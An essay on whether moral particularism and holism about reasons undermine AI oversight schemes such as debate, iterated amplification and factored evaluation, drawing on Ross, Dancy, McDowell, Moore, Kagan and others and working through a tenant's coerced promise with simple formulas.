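# Moral particularism and the decomposition of value judgements in AI oversight

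## Debate, iterated amplification and the claim that moral reasons depend on context

Debate and iterated amplification are proposed methods for supervising AI systems on questions that people find too hard to judge unaided. Both replace one hard judgement with several easier ones. Moral particularism is a family of views that deny moral principles a fundamental role in moral truth, thought or decision. Its most prominent defence starts from the idea that how a consideration counts morally depends on the rest of the case. If that idea is right, both methods may have trouble with hard ethical questions, because a person who judges one piece of a moral case without the rest may have nothing definite to judge.

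### Answers that people cannot check

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of how an overseer with limited time and ability can evaluate a more capable system. Some tasks can be checked automatically, such as a game of Go, which has a final score. For many others, a person has to supply the training signal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts these tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest ones, such as labelling an image. Others are too hard for most people to demonstrate but easy for them to judge, such as steering a robot through a backflip. Harder tasks produce output that a person can't understand without help, or that contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system might point out the flaw, but its criticism could also be flawed.

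The size of a task can make performance hard to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as possible examples of tasks "beyond human scale", where no single person can take in enough of the situation to judge how well a system is doing. Waiting for results is not always practical. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) considers advice on how to have a healthy climate in a hundred years. Following the advice for a century before grading it would be too slow for training, and very harmful if the advice was bad.

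Checking the reasoning instead of the result is also difficult. In a talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, gives the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One adviser answers that the risks outweigh the benefits, another that the surgery will pay for itself within ten years. The two answers look equally good to the patient, who cannot retrace the experts' reasoning because they know more. A good answer also has to fit the patient's preferences, so nobody could grade it on the medical facts alone.

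*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, a hypothetical AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many small decisions with several plausible options and follow rules that nobody wrote into the instructions. One such rule is that an honest analyst does not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly. The problem probably gets worse as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models produce output that is harder to criticise. The same findings show that larger models are also better critics, which suggests using AI systems to help with the judging.

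### Three schemes for dividing the work

In Debate, two AI systems give rival answers and take turns defending them in short statements. A human judge then picks the system that said the most true and useful things. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the merits of either place. The exchange follows a single line of argument, and the hope is that two strong opponents will steer it to the consideration that decides the answer. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. They also say that focusing on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple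 operation like addition, but that they do not know whether it gives the right outcome in general, a reservation that particularists have reasons to press.

In iterated amplification, a person who cannot answer a hard question alone breaks it into sub-questions. Separate copies of the current AI system answer these, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The system is then trained to produce that combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved system. At first the system answers at random and the person does all the work; later the person mostly coordinates. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might compare two designs for a city's transit system this way, asking which is more useful, which costs less and what risks each carries. Each of these questions splits further. Combining the answers requires value judgements, for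 example about which risks to accept. The trained system need not reproduce the tree of sub-questions and may learn to treat the problem as a whole. An objection to the splitting therefore applies directly to the training signal and only indirectly to the finished system.

Factored evaluation means judging the parts of an answer separately and then combining the results. It is part of a broader programme, described in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, of breaking reasoning down into many small and mostly independent tasks. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review, made a claim about it and supported the claim with a tree of sub-claims and quotations. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Participants who had not read the review then saw one step at a time, without the others, and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the support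 offered. The whole argument passed only if every step passed. Judges in Debate, by contrast, usually see the entire exchange before they decide.

How much a worker sees is a design choice. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt in which an AI forecaster has to write sub-questions for colleagues who "don't know the top-level question", along with a background note containing everything those colleagues need to know. Whoever writes such a note has to decide what belongs in it before the answers come back, and in a moral case that decision may already contain most of the moral judgement.

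### Holism, atomism, particularism and generalism

A reason here is a feature of a case that counts for or against an action, and its valence is the direction in which it counts. Holism about reasons is the view that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or neither. A receptive audience is an enabler, which means that it allows the humour to be a reason for speaking but is not itself that reason. Offensiveness can be a disabler, which stops the humour from counting at all. This differs from outweighing, where the humour still counts but a stronger consideration prevails. Context can also strengthen or weaken a reason without reversing it, as when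 a joke would lift an unduly sombre mood.

Atomism about reasons is the opposing view that a feature that is a reason for or against something in one case counts in the same direction wherever it occurs. An atomist can say that the humour was only part of the reason, and that the whole reason was something larger, such as the remark's being funny, inoffensive and welcome to its hearers, which might count in the same direction everywhere. Holism is a claim about what is possible, so a holist can accept that some features happen to count the same way in every actual case.

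Moral generalism is a family of views that give moral principles a fundamental role, which particularists deny they have. A principle may be a standard, which explains why actions are right or wrong, or a guide, which people use to decide what to do. Someone may reject one kind of principle and keep the other. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done the most to defend radical particularism, bases his argument for it on holism.

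It is easy to slide from holism to the claim that reasons do not add up. The two need separating. A combining rule is a function from all the reasons in a case, with their directions and weights, to an overall verdict. The simplest rule is additive:

verdict = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is the fixed, separate contribution of one feature, positive if it favours the action and negative if it opposes it. If holism is true, nobody can draw up a list of these contributions that holds for all cases. But a holist can still add. Context might settle what each feature contributes in the case at hand, and the verdict might then be the plain sum. Reasons can also fail to add up without any of them changing direction. Suppose that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Having promised the same thing twice is still hardly twice the reason. The discrepancy is an interaction, the part of a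 verdict that no sum of separate contributions can reproduce.

Selim Berker, a critic of particularism, attributes to particularists the claim that no finite statement of the combining rule exists. This is much stronger than saying that the rule is not additive, and does not follow from it. In Ought's experiment, for example, the rule is that an argument fails if any step fails, which is not additive but can be stated briefly.

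The claim that there are no moral principles is also distinct from holism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists reply to the argument from holism that a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. On one reading of Kant, for example, a principle makes somebody's happiness count in favour of an action when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and count for nothing otherwise. Dancy answers that under holism such principles would be "cosmic accidents". It is also possible to doubt the value of seeking some principles without accepting holism. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, held that certain types of conduct, such as acts of gratitude, are always in some sense obligatory, yet he saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what one ought to do overall.

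These claims have different consequences for a supervisor. If reasons change direction between cases, whoever answers a moral sub-question needs to know enough about the case. If reasons do not combine by addition, a tally of correct sub-answers can still give the wrong verdict. If no finite rule can combine them, the schemes most affected are those that need a rule in advance. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, for example, all parties agree at the outset on a simple algorithm that turns answers about sub-claims into an answer about the original claim. Iterated amplification is less affected, because a person combines the answers and may use judgement that nobody has written down.

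### The tenant case

A property manager asks an AI adviser about a tenant who promised to leave her flat by Friday. The adviser proposes holding her to the promise. She made it only because a letting agent had threatened her with a penalty that did not exist.

Suppose the manager splits up the problem and sends one worker, human or AI, only the question "Does her promise count in favour of holding her to the date?" The worker thinks of ordinary promises and says yes. Now suppose another tenant made the same promise in the same words, but after an honest conversation and because she had found somewhere else to live. The worker would receive an identical question about her, and yes would be a good answer. For the tenant whom the agent deceived, the natural answer is that the promise gives the manager no claim on her. One might even think that it counts against holding her to the date, since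 enforcing it would let the deception succeed. The same words call for different answers in the two cases, so the question has no answer until the worker knows about the threat.

One could reply that a promise is a default reason, a feature that counts in a given direction unless something in the case explains why it does not. The worker could then sensibly answer "yes, unless there is an exception". But anyone who sees only the promise still can't tell whether an exception applies to this tenant.

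Asking about the threat separately does not solve the problem. Another worker may well report that deceiving a tenant counts heavily against holding her to what she said, and the manager would then weigh that report against the promise. But if the threat disabled the promise, the promise should have no weight at all. The error could matter in practice. If another renter is waiting for the flat, for example, giving weight to the promise might change the manager's decision.

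### Facts, moral features and steps of argument

The manager could divide the case in other ways, and the objection does not apply equally to all of them. One way is to ask only factual questions, such as whether the tenant promised, whether the agent mentioned a penalty, and whether the lease contains one. The answers do not depend on the right moral verdict, and holism about reasons gives no ground for doubting them. Many entries in the transit example are of this kind, such as the construction costs of comparable projects. But a factual split can leave out relevant questions. Somebody has to think of asking about the penalty, and knowing that it is worth asking about takes some moral sense of the case.

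The objection applies fully when the case is split into its moral features, by asking how much the promise counts and how much the deception counts. The transit example also includes a question of this kind. Under costs, Christiano and colleagues list the sub-task "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much people care about the near future over the distant one. A holist may doubt that one answer would suit every project. But holism is compatible with assessing a feature in light of the whole case, so the force of the objection depends largely on whether whoever answers the sub-question can see the whole case.

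Steps of argument are harder to classify. "She promised to leave by Friday, so she ought to leave by Friday" looks reasonable when checked on its own. An extra premise never invalidates a valid step in a mathematical proof, but the premise about the threat undermines this one. The same thing happens in non-moral reasoning. One claim in Ought's experiment was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The opposing expert could answer only with short quotations, and the evidence was scattered across the review. Debate provides the obvious protection, an opponent who may bring in the missing premise, but the opponent also needs enough room to make the point in a form the judge can use.

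Context-dependence could thus be a more or less serious problem for these schemes. Splitting moral questions would be unsound if it could produce the wrong verdict even when every sub-answer was correct. It would be unreliable if it could produce the right verdict but people and AI systems often left out the feature that mattered. Or it might only take more work, possibly much more, because each sub-question has to include more details of the case. If twenty features might each be present or absent, and any of them could change the force of a promise, a complete set of instructions would have to cover 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, although a manager dealing with one tenant needs to settle only one.

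## Why particularists think a consideration can change its moral force

Particularists agree with Ross (1930), who denied in *The Right and the Good* that any principle leads from the considerations in a case to the right action. But they reject his belief that each consideration always counts in the same direction, and their case against it rests largely on examples.

### Ross and Hare

Ross considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He thinks this person should break it, because the duty to relieve distress is more pressing here than the duty to keep a promise. He calls both prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as fulfilling a promise, that would make it a duty proper if the act had no other morally significant feature. His list of prima facie duties, which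 he does not claim is complete, covers keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring others.

Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be an illusion. He meant an objective fact about the act that persists even when another duty prevails. He observed that someone who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and recognises a duty to make it up to the other person somehow.

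Ross thought that keeping a promise is prima facie right whatever else is true of the act, just as an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area. But whether the act is actually right depends on its whole nature. Ross compared judging this to judging a poem, since nobody deduces how beautiful a poem is from its particular beauties and defects.

On Ross's view, a worker who is asked only whether the tenant's promise counts in favour of holding her to the date can correctly say yes. The difficulty comes when somebody has to combine the answers, because Ross could only advise that person to study the whole situation and form an opinion. His theory therefore gives a reason to distrust a mechanical tally of the answers, but not the individual answers.

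Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, explains why Ross is harder to refute than a believer in absolute rules. An absolute principle makes every action of some type wrong overall, or right overall. If one principle condemns all actions of type A and another approves all actions of type B, a single action of both types shows that one of the principles is false. A morality with several such principles therefore has no room for genuine reasons on both sides of a case. Ross's principles are contributory, meaning that they specify only whether a feature counts for or against an action, so a case in which lying is the right thing to do does not refute him. A critic would need a case in which an action's being a lie does not count against it at all, or even counts in its favour.

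R. M. Hare was a more immediate opponent for Dancy. Hare defended universalizability, roughly the requirement that someone who calls one action wrong must also call any relevantly similar action wrong. Dancy took this to imply atomism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reading of Hare is open to objection, and it does seem too strong. Two actions can share one feature and differ in many others that matter, and universalizability in this rough form constrains only judgements about actions that match in every relevant respect. A particularist can accept that constraint, so Ross is a better target than Hare.

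### Reasons that change direction

Holists say that any reason could count differently in some other possible case, as the humour of a remark does.

One clear example can refute a claim like Ross's about one feature. If a promise has no force in even one possible case, then promises do not always count in favour of keeping them. But the example does not establish holism, which is a claim about every reason, and a supervisor cannot infer from it how many actual promises have no force.

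Dancy therefore adds a more general argument, which starts outside morality. If something looks red to someone, that is normally a reason for her to believe it is red. But suppose she also believes she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The red appearance is now a reason to believe the thing is blue, and is no longer even an outweighed reason to believe it is red. Reasons for action can also reverse. An action's illegality is often a reason against doing it, but may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes with private life. Dancy argues that there is a presumption that moral reasons behave in the same way. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, so it would be strange if those reasons had a logic of their own.

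This presumption is easy to overrate. Looking red is evidence of being red only because of how eyesight normally works, and the drug changes how it works. An atomist can agree that reasons which depend on such a connection vary with it, but still maintain that more basic reasons, such as the reason against causing pain, do not vary. Dancy allows that there might be some invariant reasons, and denies only that morality depends on a supply of them. A supervisor could safely ask about invariant reasons in isolation, but would first have to know which reasons are invariant.

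### How context acts on a reason

Holists need to distinguish the reasons in a case from the background conditions that act on them. The tenant's promise to leave by Friday is a reason for her to leave. Her being well enough to leave is an enabler, because if she were too ill to get out of bed, the promise would give her no reason to go on Friday. The letting agent's false threat is a disabler. An intensifier strengthens a reason, as when she repeats an honest promise after the manager has explained how much depends on it. An attenuator weakens a reason, as when the manager has told her that a few days either way would hardly matter.

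These distinctions create a practical difficulty for anyone who asks an assistant to list the considerations for and against an action, because enablers are neither. The tenant's good health will probably not appear on the list, even though the promise would have no force without it.

The distinctions are also open to challenge, because holists have to explain why atomists are wrong to treat the background conditions as parts of one larger reason.

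Philosophers sympathetic to particularism disagree about whether the same variation affects features described in moral terms. Some accept the general claim that an action's being just is a reason in its favour. Dancy rejects even principles like this, which connect one moral concept with another, so on his view justice need not always count the same way. Courage is an easier example. A burglar who calmly crosses an icy roof to reach a window seems to show courage, but this does not seem to make the burglary any better, and it may make it worse, since a more timid burglar would have given up.

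One could reply that nerve used for theft is not real courage, but then nobody can tell whether an action is courageous without first judging its purpose. The same problem arises with justice. If injustice always counts against an action, a worker who knows nothing about the tenant can still say that injustice would count against evicting her. But the manager wants to know whether this eviction would be unjust, and the worker can't answer that without knowing about the threat.

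### McDowell on rules and patterns

John McDowell, who does not usually call himself a particularist, gave two further arguments. One concerns codification, the attempt to write down what a morally competent person knows. In a 1979 paper, he described this knowledge as a distinctive way of seeing situations that comes from a person's character, not from applying universal principles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this view with Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. Someone who has learned the rule "be kind" still has to recognise what would be kind in a particular situation. A further rule for recognising kindness would also need applying, and so would a rule for applying that one. At some point the person must understand how to apply a rule without being given another. If so, no set of written instructions for being kind can be complete, however long it is.

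This argument may prove too much. It seems to apply to every concept, yet people routinely divide up factual work using concepts that nobody has fully codified. According to the encyclopedia, Kantians would have little to worry about if moral principles turned out to be no worse off than elementary rules of logic. Generalists also point out that a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar consists of rules. McDowell's argument therefore gives a supervisor a reason to rely on competent judges instead of a rulebook, but it does not show that those judges should avoid sub-questions.

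His other argument is that the things an evaluative word covers may share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms. A blow, a joke and a long silence can all be cruel, yet they may have no neutral feature in common that distinguishes them from blows, jokes and silences that are not cruel. Philosophers call an evaluative word shapeless if its instances share no such pattern. Someone who did not see the point of calling things cruel could then memorise neutral descriptions of any number of examples and still not know how to apply the word to a new one.

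Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith deny that moral words could be shapeless. Their argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* presents it, starts from the widely accepted idea that two worlds identical in all natural respects are also identical morally. It follows that some statement of the form "whatever has natural features N₁, or N₂, or N₃, and so on, is right" is true. The list may be infinite, but people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then use it competently in new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that nobody could do this unless the items on the list had something in common that a finite mind could pick up. A statement of that pattern would be a moral principle.

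Dancy replies that people can learn a word from typical cases. Birds typically fly, and although a penguin does not, it has enough of the other typical features for people to recognise it as a bird. Birds do share an ancestry, but people used the word competently long before anyone knew that. The reply seems to show that competence does not require a single shared feature. It is less clear that the reply rules out every pattern, because having enough of the typical features is arguably a pattern too, although a very difficult one to write down. Whether or not such a pattern exists, a supervisor would have much the same difficulty replacing "Is this cruel?" with a fixed checklist of neutral facts.

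### Moore's organic unities

Adding up the values of the parts can also give the wrong total when each part keeps a fixed value. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, warned against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts. He thought that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, but that the object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it, and that consciousness of something neutral may be worth very little. The combination is therefore worth much more than the two parts added together. Moore called a whole organic if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, similarly asks whether the value of a human life is just the sum of the values of its days. Someone who prefers a life that gets steadily better to one with the same days in reverse order presumably thinks it isn't.

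Moore was not a holist of Dancy's kind, because he insisted that a part has exactly the same value in every whole to which it belongs. He thought that a thing's effects may be good in some circumstances and bad in others, but that anything good in itself is good in itself everywhere. He also rejected the idea, which he blamed on Hegel's influence, that the truth about a part is really a truth about the whole.

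The difference affects where a decomposed judgement would fail. If Moore is right, workers can value each part of a case correctly without seeing the others, and the error occurs when somebody adds up their answers. Having one person review the whole case at the end might then be enough. If Dancy is right, a worker may have no correct answer to give until she knows more about the case, and a final review would come too late to help her.

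### Kagan's additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacks a method that moral philosophers often use to find out whether a factor matters. They compare two cases that differ only in that factor. The best-known example comes from James Rachels's discussion of euthanasia, which Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, summarises. A man sets out to drown his innocent cousin and does so. In the other case, the man has the same plan but finds his cousin already drowning, and he stands by and lets him die. Neither seems morally worse than the other. The argument then goes as follows:

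1. The cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets someone die.
2. What the two men do is equally bad.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in this pair of cases.
4. So it does not matter in other cases either, including euthanasia.

Someone can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, because step 4 follows from step 3 only if a factor makes the same difference wherever it occurs. That claim follows from what Kagan calls the Additive Assumption, which says that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate positive and negative effects of its individual factors.

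A little algebra shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Let K be 1 if the agent kills and 0 if he lets someone die, and let M be 1 if he acts from malice and 0 if he does not. If badness is additive, then

badness = aK + bM

and killing makes a difference of a, with or without malice. Finding no difference in the drowning cases would mean that a is zero everywhere. But suppose there is also an interaction:

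badness = aK + bM + cKM

The moral difference between killing and letting die is now a + cM, where M is 1 if the agent is malicious and 0 if he is not. If a is 4 and c is −4, killing is no worse than letting die when the agent is malicious, but 4 units worse when he is not. Both of Rachels's men are malicious, so comparing them reveals only a + c, which is zero. For a doctor who acts from compassion, the difference is a.

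The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports two of Kagan's objections to the assumption. The first is that someone could describe another pair of cases, also differing only in killing and letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. The method, if valid, would then prove both that killing is worse and that it is not. Kagan also asks why the factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication. Multiplication would suit a disabler well, since the false threat could multiply the force of the tenant's promise by zero. Under an additive rule, the threat could only contribute a separate amount against the promise.

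Philosophers have produced such rival pairs. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill contrasts Rachels's cases with cases of his own that prompt the intuition that killing is worse than letting die. Hill infers that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken and that the mistake needs explaining. If Kagan's objection is right, each intuition might be correct about its own pair. But if philosophers could attribute every conflict between examples to an interaction, no example would count against any general claim about killing.

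Detecting an interaction between two features takes at least four cases, one for each combination of their presence and absence, to check whether the first feature makes the same difference with and without the second. A convincing set of four can show that adding up separate contributions sometimes gives the wrong answer. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary decisions, because philosophers choose cases that are exceptions. Estimating that requires a less selective sample, which some of the experiments discussed later provide.

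### Whether addition can be rescued

Brown argues that many standard counterexamples refute only a naive form of additivity. One of them is a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Suppose the four combinations have these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 |
| Vicious | −5 | 0 |

Happiness adds 6 for the virtuous person and subtracts 5 for the vicious one, so no fixed contribution from happiness could produce all four numbers. Naive additivity, which says that the value of any two facts together is the sum of their separate values, rules out the particularist view. But Brown, following Graham Oddie, points out that naive additivity has an absurd consequence. It makes "she is happy and she is happy" worth twice as much as "she is happy". These are the same fact, so they must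 have the same value, and since only zero is twice itself, every fact would have a value of zero.

Brown attributes the trouble to double-counting. In his framework, two propositions can overlap in content, and a correct sum counts the shared content only once. The value of "virtuous and happy" is then the value of "virtuous" plus the value of "either not virtuous or happy". With the numbers above, these are 11 and −1, which add up to 10. Similarly, "either not virtuous or not happy" has a value of −7, and 11 − 7 is 4, the value of being virtuous and unhappy. Almost any set of values for complete situations has an additive description of this kind. Schwarz's *Is value additive?* also defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features.

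A supervisor would find these parts difficult to use. People can judge whether someone's happiness is good, but hardly anyone has an opinion about the value of her being either happy or not virtuous. The figure of −1 came from the values of the four complete situations, which somebody had to judge first.

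## Generalist replies: context-dependence without giving up principles

A generalist can deny holism, the view that reasons change direction from case to case, or accept it and argue that moral principles still hold. Garrett Cullity, in his half of Cullity and Holton (2002), *Particularism and Moral Theory*, points out that whether holism is true and whether there are such principles are independent questions. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz reject holism but agree with particularists that no exceptionless principle of finite length leads from a neutral description of an action to a moral verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith defend such principles and are prepared to accept holism.

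### Building the context into the reason

Some atomists reply that holists describe reasons incompletely, because what holists call reasons, enablers and disablers are all parts of one larger "whole" reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Jonathan Bennett, Crisp, Brad Hooker and Raz as defenders of this view. The two sides may agree about exactly when a person has a reason, but according to Cullity they disagree about what that reason is. If someone would enjoy an evening at the pub, the particularist says her reason to go is that she would enjoy it, while the atomist says it is at least that she would enjoy it without sadism. The atomist's version would sound odd in conversation, but strictly accurate statements often do.

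Promises work in the same way. Väyrynen, in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, gives the example of a promise to fix somebody's bike. On the atomist's account, the full reason to fix it is that the speaker made an informed and uncoerced promise, that fixing the bike is morally permissible, and so on. So the tenant whom the letting agent deceived did not have the same reason to leave as the tenant who promised after an honest conversation. A worker who hears only about "her promise" has only part of the reason, which is why the worker can't tell whether it counts for or against leaving.

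Cullity sets out three arguments for whole reasons. One is that a fact can be a reason for an action only if it guarantees that there is a reason for the action. Enjoyment alone doesn't guarantee this, because some kinds of enjoyment give no reason at all, so the reason must include the kind of enjoyment. Raz starts from the premise that nothing about value is arbitrary, so if a fact is a reason in one case and not in another, some difference between the cases must explain why. Particularists leave that difference out of the reason. A reason is whatever counts in favour of an action, so Raz finds it strange that something relevant to evaluating the action should be no part of the reasons for or against it.

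Crisp argues that naming a virtue or vice usually explains the holist's examples. Lying is only sometimes dishonest, and breaking the law is sometimes unjust but sometimes what justice requires. Crisp concludes that the ultimate reasons are dishonesty and injustice, which always count the same way. In *Ethics without reasons?* he therefore objects that Dancy's examples involve only non-ultimate reasons. He also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action.

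Particularists reply that if a reason is a large complex of facts, the same reason may seldom recur. The encyclopedia credits Price with this worry, and with a second one, that people would then rarely act for reasons. When a tenant leaves on Friday because she promised to, she probably does not have in mind the absence of every condition that could have voided the promise. Cullity similarly argues that a reason must be able to motivate a rational person who knows the facts, and so must be able to explain what she does. Such explanations depend on expectations about what is normal. Someone who explains a fire by mentioning a dropped match, for example, does not usually mention the oxygen. But Cullity thinks that some neutral considerations change direction and others never do, so he does not accept holism about every reason.

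More examples are unlikely to settle the matter because, as Väyrynen observes, each side relies on its own judgement about what exactly the reason is in a given case. What the whole reason contains matters more to the property manager. "Informed and uncoerced" breaks fairly easily into questions of fact, but other whole reasons do not. Cullity notes that excluding sadism is not enough to pick out the enjoyment that gives people reasons, since some people enjoy watching harm without malice and some enjoy destruction that hurts nobody. The only short way to cover all the exceptions may be to say that the enjoyment must be innocuous, or morally permissible. To decide whether an enjoyment is innocuous, a worker needs to know most of the case, just as she would with courage or justice. Atomism is then true, but the sub-question is almost as hard as the original one.

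### A short rule for a changeable reason

Other generalists accept holism and include in the principle itself the conditions that change how a feature counts. Väyrynen's example is the principle that having promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless deception or duress produced the promise. Schroeder's *A Matter of Principle* (2007) explains why holism cannot rule out such principles. An exceptionless generalization about a feature only has to sort the possible cases into those where the feature counts in favour of an action, those where it counts against and those where it doesn't count. Holism about that feature is true if the cases fall into more than one group, and the sorting may still be quite simple.

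Some numbers make this easier to see. Let P be 1 if the tenant promised to leave by Friday and 0 if she did not, and let D be 1 if the agent made the false threat and 0 if he did not. Suppose that the promise and the threat affect the case for holding her to the date as follows:

case for enforcement = 3P − 4PD

The promise is worth +3 without the threat and 3 − 4, or −1, with it. If each feature made a separate, fixed contribution, the promise would be worth +3 in both cases. The promise changes direction, as a holist would expect, yet the rule is one line long. Someone who thinks the threat cancels the promise without turning it into a reason against enforcement can replace the 4 with a 3.

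This rule gives the same totals as the additive rule 3P − 4D for every tenant who promised, so a manager who tested only those tenants could not tell the rules apart. They differ when the agent threatened a tenant who promised nothing. Suppose her lease ends on Friday anyway, which counts +2 in favour of holding her to the date. The first rule gives +2, but the additive rule gives 2 − 4 = −2, so a manager using the additive rule would let her stay because of a threat that had nothing to do with her lease.

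The formula also shows how close this reply is to the one about whole reasons. Let H be 1 if the tenant made an honest promise, and let E be 1 if she made a promise because of the false threat. Then 3H − E is a plain sum of fixed contributions, and it gives the same numbers as 3P − 4PD, so the manager gets the same verdicts from either formula. Väyrynen likewise says that the principle with an "unless" clause applies to the same cases as the principle that an informed and uncoerced promise is always a reason. He thinks the two may still differ as explanations, because the absence of deception may explain the tenant's reason in a different way from the promise. Hooker calls the distinction between reasons, enablers and disablers unnecessary, and argues that even if it is sound, it does not lead to particularism.

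The length of such a rule depends mostly on how the conditions affect one another. If each of ten conditions cancels the promise on its own, one clause listing all ten is enough. But if each condition can strengthen, weaken or reverse the promise depending on which others are present, the manager may need a separate entry for every combination, as with the twenty features considered earlier.

By "cosmic accidents", Dancy seems to mean that if nothing in the nature of reasons makes them behave regularly, they could fit a pattern that can be stated only by luck. According to the encyclopedia, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, for example, then it is no accident that pleasure counts in favour of an action except when it is malicious.

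Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, describes a related reply that explains a rule and its exceptions together. Perhaps inequality is bad because it is unfair. If some people have less through their own choice, the inequality may not be unfair, and then it lacks the feature that usually makes inequality bad. One could treat promises similarly. If they bind because they let people commit themselves freely, a false threat removes that freedom, so the reason promises usually bind also explains the exception.

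The charge of accident matters to the manager because she has seen only some of the cases. If the pattern in them is an accident, she has little reason to expect it to hold for the next tenant. An explanation of why false threats cancel promises would give her some reason to expect it to continue. The charge may still matter less to a supervisor than to a philosopher, since a rule that held in every case would give the right verdicts even if it held by luck.

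Schroeder suspects that Dancy was never mainly concerned with exceptionless generalizations, because holism so obviously permits them. On his reading, Dancy's target is the idea that nothing can be a reason unless something is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. Schroeder illustrates the difference with a theory on which every wrong action is wrong because God forbids it. The theory is completely general, but it does not make any action wrong in its own right. If this reading is correct, much of the dispute is about how to explain reasons, and a supervisor could accept Dancy's view and still use general rules to combine answers.

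She would still need to complete the rules. The formula for the tenant has only two features because the example has only two. Väyrynen's fuller version of the promise principle requires that the promise was informed and uncoerced, that it demands nothing impermissible, and that the person who received it has not cancelled it. It then leaves a blank for whatever else might matter. Deciding whether a promise demands anything impermissible already requires a moral judgement.

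### What "counting in favour" means without a combining rule

The formula 3P − 4PD describes how the facts determine the promise's weight. A combining rule applies after every reason has its weight. On Berker's account in *Particular Reasons* (2007), particularists hold that no finite rule can capture either how the facts determine the reasons or how the reasons determine the verdict. Berker argues that holding both views leaves the word "reason" without a clear meaning.

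He compares particularism to a strange version of Newton's physics in which the force one particle exerts on another depends on where every other particle is. No formula gives that force for all arrangements, or describes how the individual forces on a particle produce the total. A physicist who claimed that one particle was pulling another to the left would struggle to explain what she meant. She could not mean that the second particle would move left if the others were absent, because the pull might then be different. She also could not mean that the pull adds something leftward to the total, because the forces need not add.

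Berker considers several meanings of "her promise counts in favour of holding her to the date". One is that the promise would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. But if that is true in one case, it is true in every case, so on this reading the promise always counts in favour, which contradicts holism. Another is that enforcement would be less right without the promise. Holists can't accept this either, because removing the promise might change the other reasons. In Dancy's example, friendship may be a reason to do something for a friend even if doing the same thing for a stranger would be better still.

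The remaining possibility is that the promise makes some positive contribution to enforcement's being right. Berker argues that this makes sense only for some combining rules. Suppose that two reasons both count against an action, with weights r₁ = −2 and r₂ = −3. Four possible rules give these totals:

| Rule | Total |
|---|---:|
| r₁ + r₂ | −5 |
| r₁³ + r₂ | −11 |
| r₁² + r₂ | +1 |
| r₁ × r₂ | +6 |

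The cubic rule is not additive, but each reason still pushes the total in its own direction. Under the other non-additive rules, two reasons against an action combine to produce a positive case for it. Berker calls a rule quasi-additive if every reason for an action strengthens the case for it and every reason against weakens that case. Most possible rules are not quasi-additive, so particularists who say that nobody can write down the rule need to explain how they know it is quasi-additive.

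If the rule might be like the last two in the table, a supervisor who learns that a consideration counts against an action would still have no idea how it affects the verdict.

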